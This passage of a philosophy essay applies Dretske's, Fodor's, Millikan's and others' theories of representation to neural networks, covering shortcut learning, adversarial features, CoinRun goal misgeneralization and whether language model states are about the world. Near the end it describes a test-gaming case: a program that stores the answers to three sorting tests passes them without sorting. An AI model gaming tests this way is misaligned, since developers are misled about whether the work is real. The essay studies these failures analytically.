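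At p = 0.5 the inputs are independent, as in the original example, and training corrects the sum and the difference at the same rate. At p = 0 the difference never changes. At p = 0.02 training corrects the difference, but with a coefficient 1/49 as large as the one for the sum, so the network will be nearly perfect on its training examples long before it stops using x₂.

Dretske's notion of information helps somewhat here. In the 1983 précis, Dretske imagines that all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic. If this is an accident, a state can depend on a thing's being spherical without depending in the same way on its being plastic, and it then carries only the information that the thing is spherical. By this standard, a hidden unit with no connection to x₂ does not indicate x₂, however well the two match in the training set. But a unit with weights of 0.67 and 0.47 depends on both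 inputs. Some correlations are also not accidental. Cows and grass, for example, go together because farmers keep cows on grass.

### Networks that learned the other feature

In the best-known example, which may never have happened, an army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that the tank pictures had all been taken in cloudy weather and that the network had learned to recognize clouds. Versions of the story disagree about the weather and the number of photographs. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of these versions, found no original report, and considers the story an urban legend.

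*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In their pooled data, about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, and a network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network ranked a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking X-rays only by hospital system would have scored 0.861 on the pooled data.

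Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) deliberately created a shortcut by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Networks trained on these pictures do badly on the exceptions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the hidden layers of such a network and retrained only the last layer, using pictures in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%, so the hidden layers had already indicated the kind of bird. In Dretske's terms, training had constructed indicators of both bird and background, but the original last layer had recruited the background indicator too strongly.

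Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured the feature that a linear probe could decode more easily from the untrained network. This early advantage is the head start in the second row of the table, though in a real network it comes from the architecture and the pictures as well as the random weights.

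Tests that set two features against each other can exaggerate the importance of the one that wins. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, whereas ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it only 22% of the time. Many researchers concluded that such networks recognize things by texture. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, measured how much performance fell, and found that the networks relied mainly on local details of shape. The unit with final weights of 0.67 and 0.47 shows how both results can be correct. When x₁ and x₂ conflict, the sign of its output always follows x₁. But the output still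 reaches 0.41 with x₁ set to 0, and 0.59 with x₂ set to 0, so the network relies on both.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Some of the competing features are invisible to people. By changing the pixels of a photograph very slightly, one can often make a network call a dog a cat, although a person sees no difference. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether such a network is simply malfunctioning. Their experiment went as follows:

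1. Train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, pick a class at random and adjust the pixels slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Relabel the photograph with the chosen class. Most of the labels now look wrong to a person.
4. Train a new network on these photographs alone, and test it on ordinary ones.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs. In a stricter version, the new label was always the class after the true one in a fixed order, so relying on the visible object consistently gave a wrong answer. The network was still right 43.7% of the time. The faint patterns that made a dog count as a cat must therefore occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features, because they predict the label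 but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019, however, that one can construct pictures that fool a network but are almost useless for training a new one to recognize ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks may be fooled mainly because features that share the same units interfere with each other. In their small models, changing the amount of this sharing, called superposition, changed how easily the models could be fooled.

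These explanations imply different things about what a cat detector represents. If the detector has learned a faint pattern that goes with cats, then the altered dog image contains something the detector tracks. If the alteration works through interference, it raises the detector's activation without adding anything the detector indicates, which looks like misrepresentation. Different explanations may well apply to different cases.

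### Agents that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Randomizing the coin's position in as few as 2% of the training levels made agents ignore it less often.

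In a second game, the reward was a yellow line in a maze. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they mostly went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and traced the preference to the colour channel that an agent had learned to use. Changing only the random seed used in training could change the preference. This result is very close to the one in the table.

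Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed mathematically that training for the best average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. Concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward gives those rare levels more weight. In their grid worlds, such methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

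Language models also learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models associate sentence patterns with subject areas. A model could answer a nonsense question as if it were a familiar geography question with the same grammatical pattern.

### Fodor's own solution

Fodor kept the causal approach and in 1987 proposed asymmetric dependence, which starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if foxes did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state means dog if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if everything else that causes it does so only because that law holds. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, if a dog salivates at a bell because food made it salivate first, the theory would imply that salivation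 means food.

One can try to break such laws in a network by changing its weights. In the unit with a weight of 0.57 on each input, setting w₁ to 0 stops x₁ from affecting h but leaves the effect of x₂ intact, and setting w₂ to 0 does the reverse. Neither connection depends on the other, so the theory selects neither input as what h represents.

The fox raises a different difficulty, because a detector that responds to fur and snouts responds to dogs and foxes through the same weights. A change that stops it from responding to one will usually stop it from responding to the other. The Encyclopedia describes the same symmetry for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not distinguish and called jade. If jadeite could no longer cause the thought of jade, neither could nephrite, and vice versa. Fodor excluded dependence on the past, so the symmetry can't be broken by saying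 that foxes activate the detector only because it was trained on dogs.

Electrodes make the problem worse. If a current can trigger a brain state directly, then something other than dogs can cause that state without depending on dogs at all. The same can easily be done in a trained network, because a researcher can set any activation to any value.

### The frog and the pellet

The standard example for theories based on function is a frog that strikes at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. According to Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, the frog's internal state could represent a small dark moving thing, a fly or food. The frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to get food.

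Ruth Millikan determines what a state means by looking at its consumer, the system that uses it, as with the beaver's tail splash. The frog's tongue mechanism needs food to be there to do its job, so on her account the state means food, and the frog is mistaken when a pellet triggers it.

Karen Neander determines what the state represents by looking at its producer, the visual system that generates it. When the frog snaps at a pellet, this system is doing just what it evolved to do, so Neander finds it strange to call the result an error. On this view, the state represents a small dark moving thing, so it is accurate when the frog sees a pellet.

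The same choice arises for networks that learn shortcuts. In each row below, suppose that a state responds to the feature in the second column:

| System | What the state responds to (Neander) | What success depended on (Millikan) | Test case | Neander's verdict | Millikan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Small dark moving thing | Food | Pellet | Correct | Error |
| Bird sorter | Water in the background | Waterbird | Landbird over water | Correct | Error |
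| CIFAR-10 network | Faint pattern | Cat | Altered dog | Correct | Error |
| CoinRun agent | End of the level | Coin | Coin halfway along | Correct | Error |

According to Bergman, Martínez has pointed out that the two sides favour different quantities. One is the probability that a state is true when it occurs, which is greatest for low contents such as "small dark thing". The other is the value of a true state, which is greatest for high contents such as "food". The training set of birds had 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water backgrounds, so a perfect water detector would be right about the background every time it responded but right about the bird only 85% of the time. The score for "waterbird" should still depend on the bird.

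Both positions tend to lead to contents their defenders don't want. Neander gave the example of a male hoverfly that chases females. If content is whatever the chase needed to leave descendants, the fly is mistaken whenever the female is infertile or about to be eaten. David Papineau tried to avoid this by counting only what the consumer is specifically responsible for, which for the frog is catching flying insects. Bergman asks why it is not catching non-poisonous flying insects, since nothing else in the frog checks for poison. In a photograph sorter, the loss fell when the output matched the label, so the same reasoning leads from "waterbird" to "picture that someone labelled waterbird". Neander's view leads in the other direction, from the small dark thing to the pattern of light on the retina, or from water to pixels. How far along the causal chain content lies is a separate problem.

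The two theories also disagree about whether a CoinRun agent that fails has the wrong goal or a false belief, though its behaviour is the same either way. If the state that guides its running represents the end of the level, the agent sees its surroundings correctly but has the wrong goal, as Langosco and colleagues' term "goal misgeneralization" suggests. If the state represents the coin, the agent has the right goal but a false belief about where the coin is.

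Evidence from inside a similar agent favours the first reading. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to reach cheese placed near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Eleven channels in the network tracked where the cheese was, and changing them could partly redirect the agent. The network therefore had information about the cheese's true position that affected its movements, so a false belief about the cheese doesn't convincingly explain why the agent also tended to head for the corner. A separate test would be needed to show whether the CoinRun agents also tracked the misplaced coin.

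Neither Millikan's theory nor Neander's determines which input is represented by the unit that gave x₁ and x₂ equal weight. The unit responds equally to both inputs, and both equaled the target whenever the network succeeded.

### Ryder's search for a common source

Dan Ryder proposes that when two features go together, a state may represent whatever explains why they do, rather than either feature. In *On thinking of kinds* (2006), he objects that Dretske's theory cannot exclude a thing's local signs from what an indicator represents. If an indicator was recruited partly for its link to tigers, it was also recruited partly for its links to the stripes and tails through which it detected them. Ryder reports that Dretske acknowledged this difficulty in correspondence.

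The proposal rests on SINBAD, a theory of the brain's pyramidal cells. Each cell has several main dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, and each dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much activity as the others. Suppose one dendrite receives signals about green balls and beaks, and another receives signals about whistles and feathers. If a ball and a whistle happen to occur together once, the dendrites match. But when the next ball appears without a whistle, only one dendrite contributes activity, and both connections eventually fade. Beaks and feathers keep occurring together, so their connections grow. The cell ends up responding to birds, because birds are the reason beaks and feathers occur together.

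Ryder argues that evolution favoured such cells because common sources are useful for prediction. Once a cell corresponds to a source, it can learn many more signs of that source. The cell's function is therefore to correspond to the source that explains how its dendrites came to match each other. If a dog in poor light once activated a developing cat cell and set back its progress, the dog is not part of the cell's content. If cats and dogs both explain the cell's success, Ryder calls the cell equivocal.

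Ryder's account suits features with a natural common source much better than it suits the shortcuts. The researchers used a pasting rule to put waterbirds with water in the artificial photographs, and it is hard to believe that any hidden unit represented that rule. CoinRun is more promising, because Ryder counts artefacts and events among the sources. A state might represent the finish of a level as one thing, with the wall and the coin both signs of it. A coin halfway along would then be a misleading sign of the finish.

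Ordinary networks, however, do not learn by matching dendrites. Training adjusts them to reduce an outside error, and it reinforces a useful background feature as readily as a useful sign of a kind. Ryder's theory might apply more directly to methods that train a network to give matching activations for two views of the same object, but someone would still have to show that these methods work because they find common sources.

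### Buckner's appeal to where learning is heading

What a state represents depends on the past in Dretske's and Millikan's theories, and on present laws in Fodor's. In Buckner's definition, it depends on what further learning is likely to make the state indicate better in its environment.

Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so there was no ideal learning period to fix the meaning. But she would predictably learn to separate them with more experience, so her state already meant "cat" and she was wrong about the tiger. Frogs, by contrast, are "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever", as Fodor remarked. Buckner concludes that a frog that cannot learn from its mistakes has no forward-looking content.

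The theory gives a clear answer for the hidden unit whenever p is above 0. If 2% of the examples will separate the inputs and reward x₁, learning is heading for a weight of 0 on x₂, so h is already about x₁ even though it still responds to both. If the inputs will never differ, learning is not heading towards either one. Buckner quotes William James, who doubted in 1890 that we would ever distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

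So two units with the same weights and the same history can differ in content because of examples that neither has met. Buckner can accept this, since the definition mentions the environment. The content of a CoinRun agent's unit then depends on whether the researchers will continue training with the coin at the end of the level or in random places. Once they freeze the weights, the agent is in the same position as the frog. Buckner also declines to rest the theory on supervised networks, because a programmer or "oracle" supplies the right answers, and a theory of content should explain what makes an answer right. That excludes the X-ray and bird networks.

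The theory does suggest a good experiment, modelled on one with ravens. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tested whether ravens represent another bird's seeing, or only the direction of its gaze. They taught ravens to find food by watching through a peephole while an experimenter hid it. Later, when the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole and heard recorded raven sounds, they behaved as if another bird were watching, although no gaze was visible. One could similarly teach a game-playing agent a new sign of where the coin is, such as an arrow, and see whether the behaviour it had already learned transfers to that sign.

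### Could the content simply be indeterminate?

A last possibility, which Bergman defends, is that nothing settles whether the frog's state means speck or insect. He observes that theorists disagree about both which content is right and how to pick it out, and he thinks the best explanation is that no single content is right. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem. Bergman first compared the case to vague words such as "bald", which are meaningful although they have no sharp boundary.

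In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) decided that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon but kept the main claim that the frog's state has several contents at once, each with its own standard of correctness. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct about a speck and incorrect about an insect. One objection is that a state should be simply true or false. Bergman replies that a representation can be correct in some respects and not others, even if truth itself does not come in degrees.

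This does not make every content acceptable. The candidates are limited to conditions that helped to explain past success. Pellets never fed a frog's ancestors, so "insect or pellet" is not among them. That also answers the original disjunction problem for a dog detector that has never met a fox. Foxes contributed nothing to its training, and a fox that sets it off counts as an error. (Bergman admits that one must also exclude artificial conditions such as "insect before a certain date or pellet after it", and he thinks that every theory needs some way to do this.)

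When features went together in training, by contrast, both contributed. What the unit with equal weights represents seems indeterminate, because neither its history nor its present responses distinguish x₁ from x₂. The bird networks are less evenly balanced, because their training set included 56 waterbirds over land. To the extent that a state helped the network label those correctly, its success depended on the bird and not on the water. The original CoinRun levels had no such exceptions. The program rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but in every training level that was the same as reaching the end.

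## Do internal states represent the world, or only pixels and text?

Suppose a camera records the light from a dog in a garden as pixels, and a photograph sorter turns the pixels into successive layers of activations. A high activation in a late layer correlates with the dog, the light, the pixels and the earlier activations. The distance problem is to say which of these the activation represents. Unusual photographs can separate cows from grass, because the two merely occur together. Separating the dog from the pixels is much harder, because they are stages of a single causal process.

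The strength of the correlation favours the wrong end of the chain. The network computes C from the pixels alone, so

I(C; dog) ≤ I(C; pixels)

and C never carries more information about the dog than about the pixels. As with Shea's brain states, the strongest correlation is usually with a neighbouring stage, so it cannot pick out the dog.

### Many routes to one source

Dretske's answer starts from animals that can detect the same thing in several ways, like the imagined bacterium with both a magnet and a light sensor. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show a dog, half of them from the front and half from the side, and that a hidden unit responds to both views and to nothing else:

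| Candidate for what the unit indicates | Probability given a high activation |
|---|---|
| A dog | 1 |
| Front-view pixels | 0.5 |
| Side-view pixels | 0.5 |
| Front-view or side-view pixels | 1 |

Under Dretske's strict definition, the unit indicates a dog but does not indicate either view alone. The last row shows the disjunction problem again, at the level of pixels. Dretske replied that the cues a learner uses keep changing while the meaning stays the same.

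Real image networks do contain merged routes. *Zoom In* found separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which later units combine. By Dretske's reasoning, a combined unit is a better candidate for representing dog heads than the units that feed it. An edge detector in the first layer, which depends on one small patch of pixels, is a poor candidate for representing anything beyond a pattern of light. So as later layers merge more routes, what their units represent can shift from pixels towards the dog. This result is sensible, but it depends on the network still being able to learn. Once developers freeze the weights, the set of pixel patterns that activate the unit is fixed, and Dretske's reply has to rely on the period when that set was still growing.

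For a classifier trained on labels, it is harder to say what brought the routes together. The left-facing and right-facing views both come from dogs, but annotators also typed "dog" for both. If they had sorted the same photographs by the direction the animal faces, nothing in training would have favored merging the two views. Suppose instead that the annotators call every wolf a dog. The error signal then strengthens the unit's response to wolves as well, and the common source of all its routes is "things annotators call dogs".

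The distance problem therefore arises twice. One chain runs from the dog through the pixels to the activation, and another from the dog through the annotator's judgement and the label to the error. Dretske's answer works well for the first chain, and better than one might expect for the second, provided there are many annotators. If each makes different mistakes, the best explanation for their labels agreeing is that they were looking at dogs. Shared mistakes, like the one about wolves, do not cancel out.

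### The Vector Grounding Problem

Both chains get longer for a language model trained only on text. People see dogs and write about them, and the model receives what they wrote. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything on their own. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more definitions.

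Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raised the same question about the vectors, or lists of numbers, inside neural networks. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that a model's internal states can be about the world outside language, whatever human readers project onto them. The states have to meet two conditions:

1. They stand in suitable causal-informational relations to things in the world.
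2. They have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information.

Neither condition requires understanding or consciousness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models have either. They also set aside other senses of "grounding", such as linking the word "football" to a stored sensation of kicking. That link connects one representation to another but does not explain how either connects to a football.

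The first condition is easier to meet. People who encountered fires wrote the sentences about fire, so the text carries information about fires. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us know about quarks and ancient cities through similarly indirect chains, though they concede that a language model differs substantially in depending on such chains completely. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that a state can represent something that did not cause it. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

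Fine-tuning on human preferences is the clearer way to meet the second condition. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If the raters reward factual accuracy, states that help produce true answers gain influence because they carry information about the facts. A model that invents a court case can still have states about the law, because training established a standard for those states that the model has failed to meet.

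Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states have content, when most of what makes these models impressive comes from pretraining, the long first stage of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system need not be impressive to have states with content, since many simple organisms have them. They accept the strange consequence that two models with identical weights could differ in content. If a model went through pretraining only and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ended up with exactly the weights of a fully fine-tuned model, the states that owe their content to preferences in the fine-tuned model would lack that content in the pretrained one.

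The second route, which they defend more tentatively, is pretraining alone. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe. If each of ten facts can be worded in a thousand ways, a model that memorised every wording would need 10,000 entries, whereas a model that tracked which fact was being described could reuse what it had learned about wording. Predicting text efficiently therefore favours states that track what the text is about. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, and their best example is the Othello network, whose record of the board helps it predict legal moves.

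Othello is weaker evidence than it seems that internal states represent the world rather than text. A list of moves completely determines the board, so the position of the discs is a complicated fact about the text. The training games were random, and no one had played them on a physical board. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to that conclusion, note that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. The network shows that training on prediction can recruit a state for tracking hidden structure, but not whether it can recruit one for tracking dogs, which no text determines.

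### The case for text

Critics of this view can accept that training selects internal states and still deny that it selects them for tracking the world. The simplest case is a word embedding, a list of numbers that stands in for a word. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, trains a small network to predict missing words from their neighbours and then keeps some of its weights as the embeddings. Grindrod cites a proof that one version of the method in effect compresses a table of how strongly words go together. Up to a constant, the embedding u of "dog" and the embedding v of a neighbouring word such as "barks" satisfy

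u · v ≈ log [ P(dog, barks) / (P(dog) · P(barks)) ]

This ratio also appears in the formula for mutual information, but here both items are words. If "barks" appears near "dog" 20 times as often as expected by chance, the right side is about 3 (using natural logarithms).

Mallory (2026) argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mallory relies on a theory like Millikan's, in which the system that uses a representation determines its content. The part of the network that uses an embedding responds by predicting neighbouring words, and this response is right when the embedding matches the word's usual contexts. Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for ones that both describe a situation and direct a response.

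The difference matters when patterns in the text do not match the world. Suppose most sheep are white, but people write "black sheep" three times as often as "white sheep" because white sheep are unremarkable. An embedding that reflects this ratio is misleading about the color of real sheep, but it does exactly what training shaped it to do, so on Mallory's account it contains no error.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) extends the challenge to whole language models. It argues that after pretraining their activation vectors represent co-occurrence statistics, because the selection history that teleosemantics requires does not reach the world. A thought experiment strongly supports this position. If dogs had never barked but every training text were the same, every weight update would also be the same, whereas the updates would change if dogs stayed as they are but the texts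 said that they miaow. A frog, by contrast, goes hungry if a pellet replaces the fly, even if the image on its retina is the same.

The thought experiment proves too much when applied to learning in general. Dretske's rat learns from signals in its own brain, and it would learn the same thing if the food disappeared but those signals stayed the same. Rats will in fact work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them. Every learning process responds directly to some signal that the world affects only indirectly. So the fact that training responds directly to text does not by itself show that the resulting states are about text.

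Against the slogan that models merely predict words, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be a means to predicting the next word, and that the slogan's reasoning would cast doubt on human minds too. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and an eye that tracks predators is a means to that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "training rewards predicting tokens" to "predicting tokens is all the model does". They still grant that next-word prediction does not look like an objective that would give a state a function involving the world.

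Dretske's argument about routes helps distinguish language models from Word2Vec. An ordinary embedding belongs to one word form, whereas many different texts can lead to the same later state in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the same core features respond to the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and that language-specific processing takes over only at the last step. The English and Chinese words for "small" have no letters in common and appear alongside different words, but writers in both languages use them to talk about small things.

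In a 2024 experiment, Shai and colleagues trained networks on symbols from an artificial source that moved between hidden states. The networks never received the hidden states, but their activations came to encode how probable each one was, including information that was not needed to predict the next symbol. Different strings of symbols that support the same conclusion about the source should lead to the same activations, which is again the pattern Dretske described.

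A critic can still say that each of these states represents a long disjunction of texts. But "co-occurrence statistics" then has to cover relations between languages and facts about whatever produced the text, which makes it hard to say what the phrase excludes. Mallory's conclusion is convincing for simple embeddings. For the later layers of a large model, the evidence about what activates a state favours the view that it represents something beyond the words, though this need not always be a familiar human category. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for prediction without dividing up the world as people do.

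### Whose standard of success?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning only redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotations. Fine-tuning should be the strongest support for the claim that models represent the world, because raters can reward truth directly, but raters will also reward a falsehood they are sure of.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) raises a different objection. When a frog's detector fails, that same frog goes without food. In preference tuning, the rater is the one in contact with the world, and the model's states change in response to a number that scores a piece of text. On this view, the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters.

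A small example shows what the parties disagree about. Suppose that a network has to say how the functions in a programming library behave, and that the manual is wrong about 10% of them. Two hidden units with frozen incoming weights are available. One indicates what a function really does, which it picks up from version numbers and users' complaints, and the other indicates what the manual says. Both activations are +1 or −1, so the average of their product is 0.8. Training then settles on these outgoing weights:

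| What the output has to match | Weight on what the function does | Weight on what the manual says |
|---|---|---|
| Text by authors who copied the manual | 0 | 1 |
| Verdicts of raters who consult the manual | 0 | 1 |
| Verdicts of raters who catch half of the manual's mistakes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Text by authors who ran their code | 1 | 0 |
| The result of running the code | 1 | 0 |

The third row follows from the averages. The verdicts match each unit in 95% of cases, so the average product of each unit and the verdict is 0.9, which equals 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5.

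The ICML paper's claim about human beliefs fits the second row perfectly but the fourth row badly. Although the feedback in the fourth row consists entirely of text, the unit that gains control tracks the function, not the manual. Which unit training recruits depends on whether the standard follows the facts when common opinion departs from them. Pretraining on careful text can provide such a standard, and fine-tuning by careless raters can fail to. Where raters never disagree with the facts, training cannot separate truth from the raters' beliefs, and the content seems as indeterminate as in the unit that gave equal weight to two matching inputs.

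The last two rows have the same weights, but Cojocariu would treat them differently. In the fourth, the authors ran the code and the network only matched what they wrote. On Dretske's rule this makes no difference, since in both rows a unit gained control because it indicates what the function does. Cojocariu also wants the system to have its own stake in the outcome. This resembles Dretske's requirement that a desire belong to the animal, and a network in either row fails it. As an objection to indicator content, though, it has an awkward consequence for children who learn about dinosaurs from teachers who correct them. Most of those teachers have never dug up a fossil, yet few people would conclude that the children's thoughts are about their teachers' opinions. Cojocariu can answer that the word "dinosaur" builds on the children's earlier contact with other animals, and that a text-only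 model has had no such contact.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A fly controls the frog's detector from moment to moment, whereas fires affected a language model's weights only long ago and through sentences other people wrote. Settlers on Mars who brought along a model trained on Earth would soon use "outside" to mean a lethal near-vacuum, while the model would go on recommending a step outside for fresh air. But this seems to show that the model's states are out of date, and a state has to be about something to be out of date. A settler who had slept through the journey might make the same recommendation. On a historical theory of function, the model's states would still be about conditions on Earth, much as a frozen dog detector keeps its function in a city without dogs.

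*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes taking the standard of success from what people design, deploy or use a system to do, rather than from its training. Doing that is the system's function, and a component's function is to make its contribution, even if no one knows how the component works. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and certain minerals in it had the function of forming plates that resist fracture, although no Roman could have described them. Similarly, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions would have states with functions concerning the world, even if its training rewarded only prediction. This account suits engineers, who usually want to know why a model fails at its present job. But it derives content from users' intentions, which Dretske wanted a theory of content to do without. The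 same weights would also seem to differ in content when one customer uses them to answer questions and another to write parodies.

### Meaningful words without meaningful states

Grindrod argues that a language model's outputs can be meaningful even if its internal states fail every test for mental content, and thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong kind of meaning. Theories of mental content concern what makes an internal state about something, but the words a model produces belong to a language that already exists. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used the sentence, but a language model is much more closely connected to English than the ant is.

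Grindrod applies two theories of linguistic meaning, Millikan's account of language and Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans separates the people who keep a name attached to its bearer, through their dealings with that person or thing, from those who simply use the name. On his account, a model can use "Paris" meaningfully but cannot help keep the name attached to the city. New names are a difficulty for this view. Millière and Buckner describe a puzzle from Lederman and Mahowald, who noticed that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture built from typed characters, even though no earlier speaker attached those names to anything.

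*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the opposite view using ambiguous words. The string "bat" can refer to a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. If only a speaker's intention can settle which word someone has used, a system without intentions that outputs "bat" has used neither word. Grindrod's supporters could answer that the surrounding sentence usually settles it, at least well enough for readers.

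Whichever side is right, the meaning of a model's output is no evidence of what its hidden activations represent. On Grindrod's view, a model could produce a true and meaningful sentence about dogs without any internal state that represents dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière reason in the other direction, from states that have content to outputs that express that content. An indicator theory is about internal states, so Grindrod's conclusion about outputs does not directly support it.

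### Code that must run and robots that must act

Developers also train language models on results that a program can check. The model writes code, a computer runs it against tests, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. People write the tests, but a faulty solution will fail even if a programmer is certain it is correct. This case, the last row of the table, is the clearest answer to the claim that fine-tuning can aim only at human beliefs.

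It also supplies some of the coupling that Cojocariu finds missing. When a model runs its code, reads an error message and tries again, its activations depend on what has just happened in the computer. If the fault were removed, the message and the activations it caused would disappear too. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, the model together with its tools, or the whole loop over time.

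However, the facts involved are rather narrow. Training on code can recruit states that track what programs do, but it gives no new function to a state that responds to dogs unless some task depends on dogs. Tests also check only some of the behaviour that programmers care about. If the tests for a sorting function use three particular lists, a program that stores the three answers will pass too. A state that tracks "what the tests check" then earns the same reward as one that tracks "what the program should do", just as reaching the wall once earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

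Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model to the world. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, receives images directly, yet they doubt that its training sets any standard beyond correct matching. But people wrote many of the captions to say what was in the pictures, so success at matching depends on the scenes at least indirectly. If, as they hold, an accurate rater can pass on a standard that depends on the world, it is hard to see why an accurate caption or a "dog" label cannot.

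Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about bodies is more persuasive. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. RT-2 is different because its developers continued to train a model that handles pictures and text on robotic actions. They think such training plausibly selects states for carrying information that helps the robot succeed, and they mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as newer examples.

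Whether training a robot's network makes its internal states represent the world depends on how the training measures success. RT-2 learned from recorded demonstrations. This kind of training measures error as the difference between the network's movement and the recorded one, so if the human operator reached to the left of a cup and missed, the network lowers its loss by missing in the same way. Copying movements is therefore similar to predicting text, and it tracks the cup only as well as the operators did. Developers can improve this by keeping only the successful recordings, much as text about code is more reliable when its writers ran the code. If training instead rewards lifting the cup, an attempt fails when the gripper closes on empty air, regardless of what anyone did or believed beforehand.

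## Does what a state represents explain what a network does?

In an image classifier with fixed weights, the pixels determine every activation and the activations determine the label. Someone could calculate the label by hand without knowing that the photograph showed a dog. So even if a hidden activation represents dogs, it is hard to see what that fact adds to an explanation of the network's output.

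Dretske's example of a soprano raises the same problem for brains, since her high notes shatter the glass whatever her words mean. Dretske wanted the meaning of a belief, unlike the meaning of the song, to make a difference to what happens. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a 1989 passage in which he wrote that one can reject at the outset any theory on which a thing's meaning is not causally relevant.

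The soprano also suggests a test, which is to change the meaning and see whether anything else changes. Suppose that a network has two hidden units, and each copies one input line. Line 1 carries x₁ and line 2 carries x₂, the two are independent, and the target is x₁. Someone can change what the units indicate by swapping the lines:

| When the lines are swapped | What unit 1 indicates afterwards | Final outgoing weights | Output |
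|---|---|---|---|
| Never | x₁ | 1 and 0 | x₁ |
| Before training | x₂ | 0 and 1 | x₁ |
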